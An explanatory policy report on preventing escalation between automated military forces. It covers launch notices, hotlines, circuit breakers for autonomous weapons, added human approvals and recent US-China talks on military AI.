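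Advance notice can give earlier warning of danger as well as prevent false alarms. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states agreed to announce military exercises of 13,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead. Neighbouring states would then worry less about an announced exercise and would see a large unannounced gathering of troops as a sign of danger. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range ballistic missiles.

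A launch notice is useful only if the right people see it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. If software now assesses radar tracks, launch notices have to reach the software too.

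A hotline lets leaders ask about an event or explain it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. Washington and Moscow opened a direct teletype link the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why US carrier aircraft were flying towards the area. The Soviet government might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. A message like that takes minutes to write and translate, so it can help leaders limit a clash between drones but can't interrupt an exchange of cyber attacks that lasts seconds.

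### A circuit breaker for automated forces

Stock exchanges use mandatory pauses called circuit breakers. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Regulators lowered the thresholds after the 2010 flash crash, when a fall of about 9% wasn't large enough to trigger the old rule, and added five-minute pauses for individual stocks. Trading stopped market-wide four times in March 2020.

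Defense One (2015) argued that a person in the decision process could serve as a "human circuit breaker" for automated weapons. But a person approving individual shots can't always see that a whole battle is escalating out of control. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes an automatic circuit breaker. It would measure escalation by, for example, how fast the number of combatants grew, how many new fronts opened and how many types of weapon the two sides used. If the overall measure rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or reduce offensive action. Sensors would keep working so that commanders could see what was happening.

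#### Who could trip it

No one can halt a battle the way an exchange halts trading, so the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests treaties requiring every state to install the circuit breaker. It cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent, but that organisation's inspectors mainly check chemicals, factories and stockpiles, and don't have to stop a battle in progress. Few militaries would accept a remote off switch that an enemy might learn to use.

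Each state could instead install a breaker in its own forces. Suppose two drone swarms respond to every attack with three times as many drones, and one side requires an officer's approval for any response of more than 20. The exchange goes from one drone to three, then nine, and then stops because sending 27 requires approval. If the other swarm is programmed only to respond to attacks, it won't launch any more drones. A breaker on one side can therefore stop an accidental exchange, as long as the officer doesn't automatically approve the next attack.

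An enemy that wanted to fight could exploit this breaker in several ways:

- It could stay just below the threshold, taking one small island or outpost at a time.
- It could send cheap decoys to trip the breaker, then attack during the pause.
- It could seize territory quickly and use the pause to fortify it.
- It could feed the system false data, so that the breaker tripped at the wrong time or not at all.

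The center would reduce the first problem by including subtler aggression in the measure and letting defenders respond proportionally. The pause could apply to attacks on an enemy's territory and launchers but not to missile defences, which would reduce the danger of decoys. Neither change removes the advantage of seizing land quickly. The center accepts that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats in order to avoid a larger war, but it is easier to accept losing a few drones than losing a town.

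A known threshold for a pause can also make people rush to act before it is reached. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when a major share index fell 5% and closed the market when it fell 7%. Investors apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators abandoned the rule. A commander who expected an automatic pause might fire as much as possible before it began.

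#### Pauses for people

Requiring additional approvals slows decisions in a similar way. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before a president could use nuclear weapons first, the defense secretary should have to certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. They would have kept the faster procedure for responding to a nuclear attack on the United States. Since the president normally chooses when to launch a first strike, the added delay would matter little.

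Pauses can also apply to the software's development. United Nations University recommends limiting how quickly a military model can retrain itself on new data without human oversight. Otherwise, the model might behave differently within days of a minister approving it.

### Can a government afford to wait?

Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 provide evidence both for and against delaying a decision to attack. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force, much of it parked in the open. Waiting would have given up that advantage. On 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders learned hours in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, proposed a pre-emptive air strike, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, partly because she feared losing American support. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days, but the United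 States sent large shipments of arms and Israel recovered militarily.

Waiting therefore harmed Israel in 1973 but did not destroy it, and it brought a political benefit that Meir had expected. A first strike would also have achieved less than in 1967, because Egypt had since built concrete shelters for its aircraft. Waiting can mean losing for a particular force at a particular time, but governments can spend money to reduce that risk.

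Another objection is that nobody can verify an agreement about software. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check the other's computers, and crews could restore the old targets very quickly. A treaty that required a minimum delay in every autonomous weapon would have the same problem, because the owner could change the code after an inspection.

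Governments can avoid this problem by regulating what they can observe, such as how close ships come or whether missiles have warheads attached. They can also adopt measures that help them even if the rival cheats, such as aircraft shelters, submarines and limits on their own swarms. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) stressed that safeguards against surprise attack are part of a military policy, not a renunciation of one. He thought officers might support them for this reason.

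Leaders may also abandon a planned pause when pressure rises, just as China has cut off communication with the United States when the risk of misunderstanding was growing. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and restored them only after a summit in November 2023. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart.

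Physical delays are harder to drop than promises. A president can ignore a consultation rule instantly, but technicians still need time to attach warheads. Hidden submarines don't depend on anyone keeping a promise. For a machine, the best equivalent is probably a limit that only a small group of senior officials can lift, since a local commander under attack has the strongest reason to lift it.

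### What governments have agreed

The most widely supported pledge is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023. It isn't legally binding. It calls for military AI to be used within a responsible human chain of command, with safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023. China and Russia were not among them. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text dropped this.

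The declaration does not require a delay. A state could comply fully and still program a swarm to return fire within a fraction of a second.

A separate series of summits on military AI lost support as its texts became more specific. Around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in 2024. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pande, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit in Spain endorsed its successor. The United States and China both declined to sign. The 20 points in the 2026 text include human oversight of weapons, clear command chains and risk assessments, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Attendees told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made other countries hesitate too, according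 to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

#### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement by American and Chinese leaders. The statement doesn't cover the software that detects an attack or recommends a response, and it includes no means of verification. The Senate's draft defense bill would make a similar rule binding on the United States alone.

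When Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements of the AI channel from both governments, though the American text calls the technology "super intelligence".

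The incident channel could give leaders time to deliberate if it let one government warn the other that a system had malfunctioned before anyone retaliated. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models, which could include commercial chatbots as well as drones. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the talks as arms control. It considers agreed red lines on autonomous military escalation too ambitious for the next phase and recommends regular contact between technical experts instead.

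The military memorandum matters more for a clash at sea. China said the two militaries would sign it "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention*, 2026). Officers from both countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). In mid-November, Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), in the Russian magazine Profile, cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. By early December, there was no public evidence that the two sides had signed the memorandum.

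After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it will work.

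Bessent's version would probably allow machines to choose every target once a president had approved the start of a campaign. It might not cover a swarm that returned fire automatically, since one exchange may not count as a "major" operation until it has grown into one. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could sign the memorandum and define "involved".
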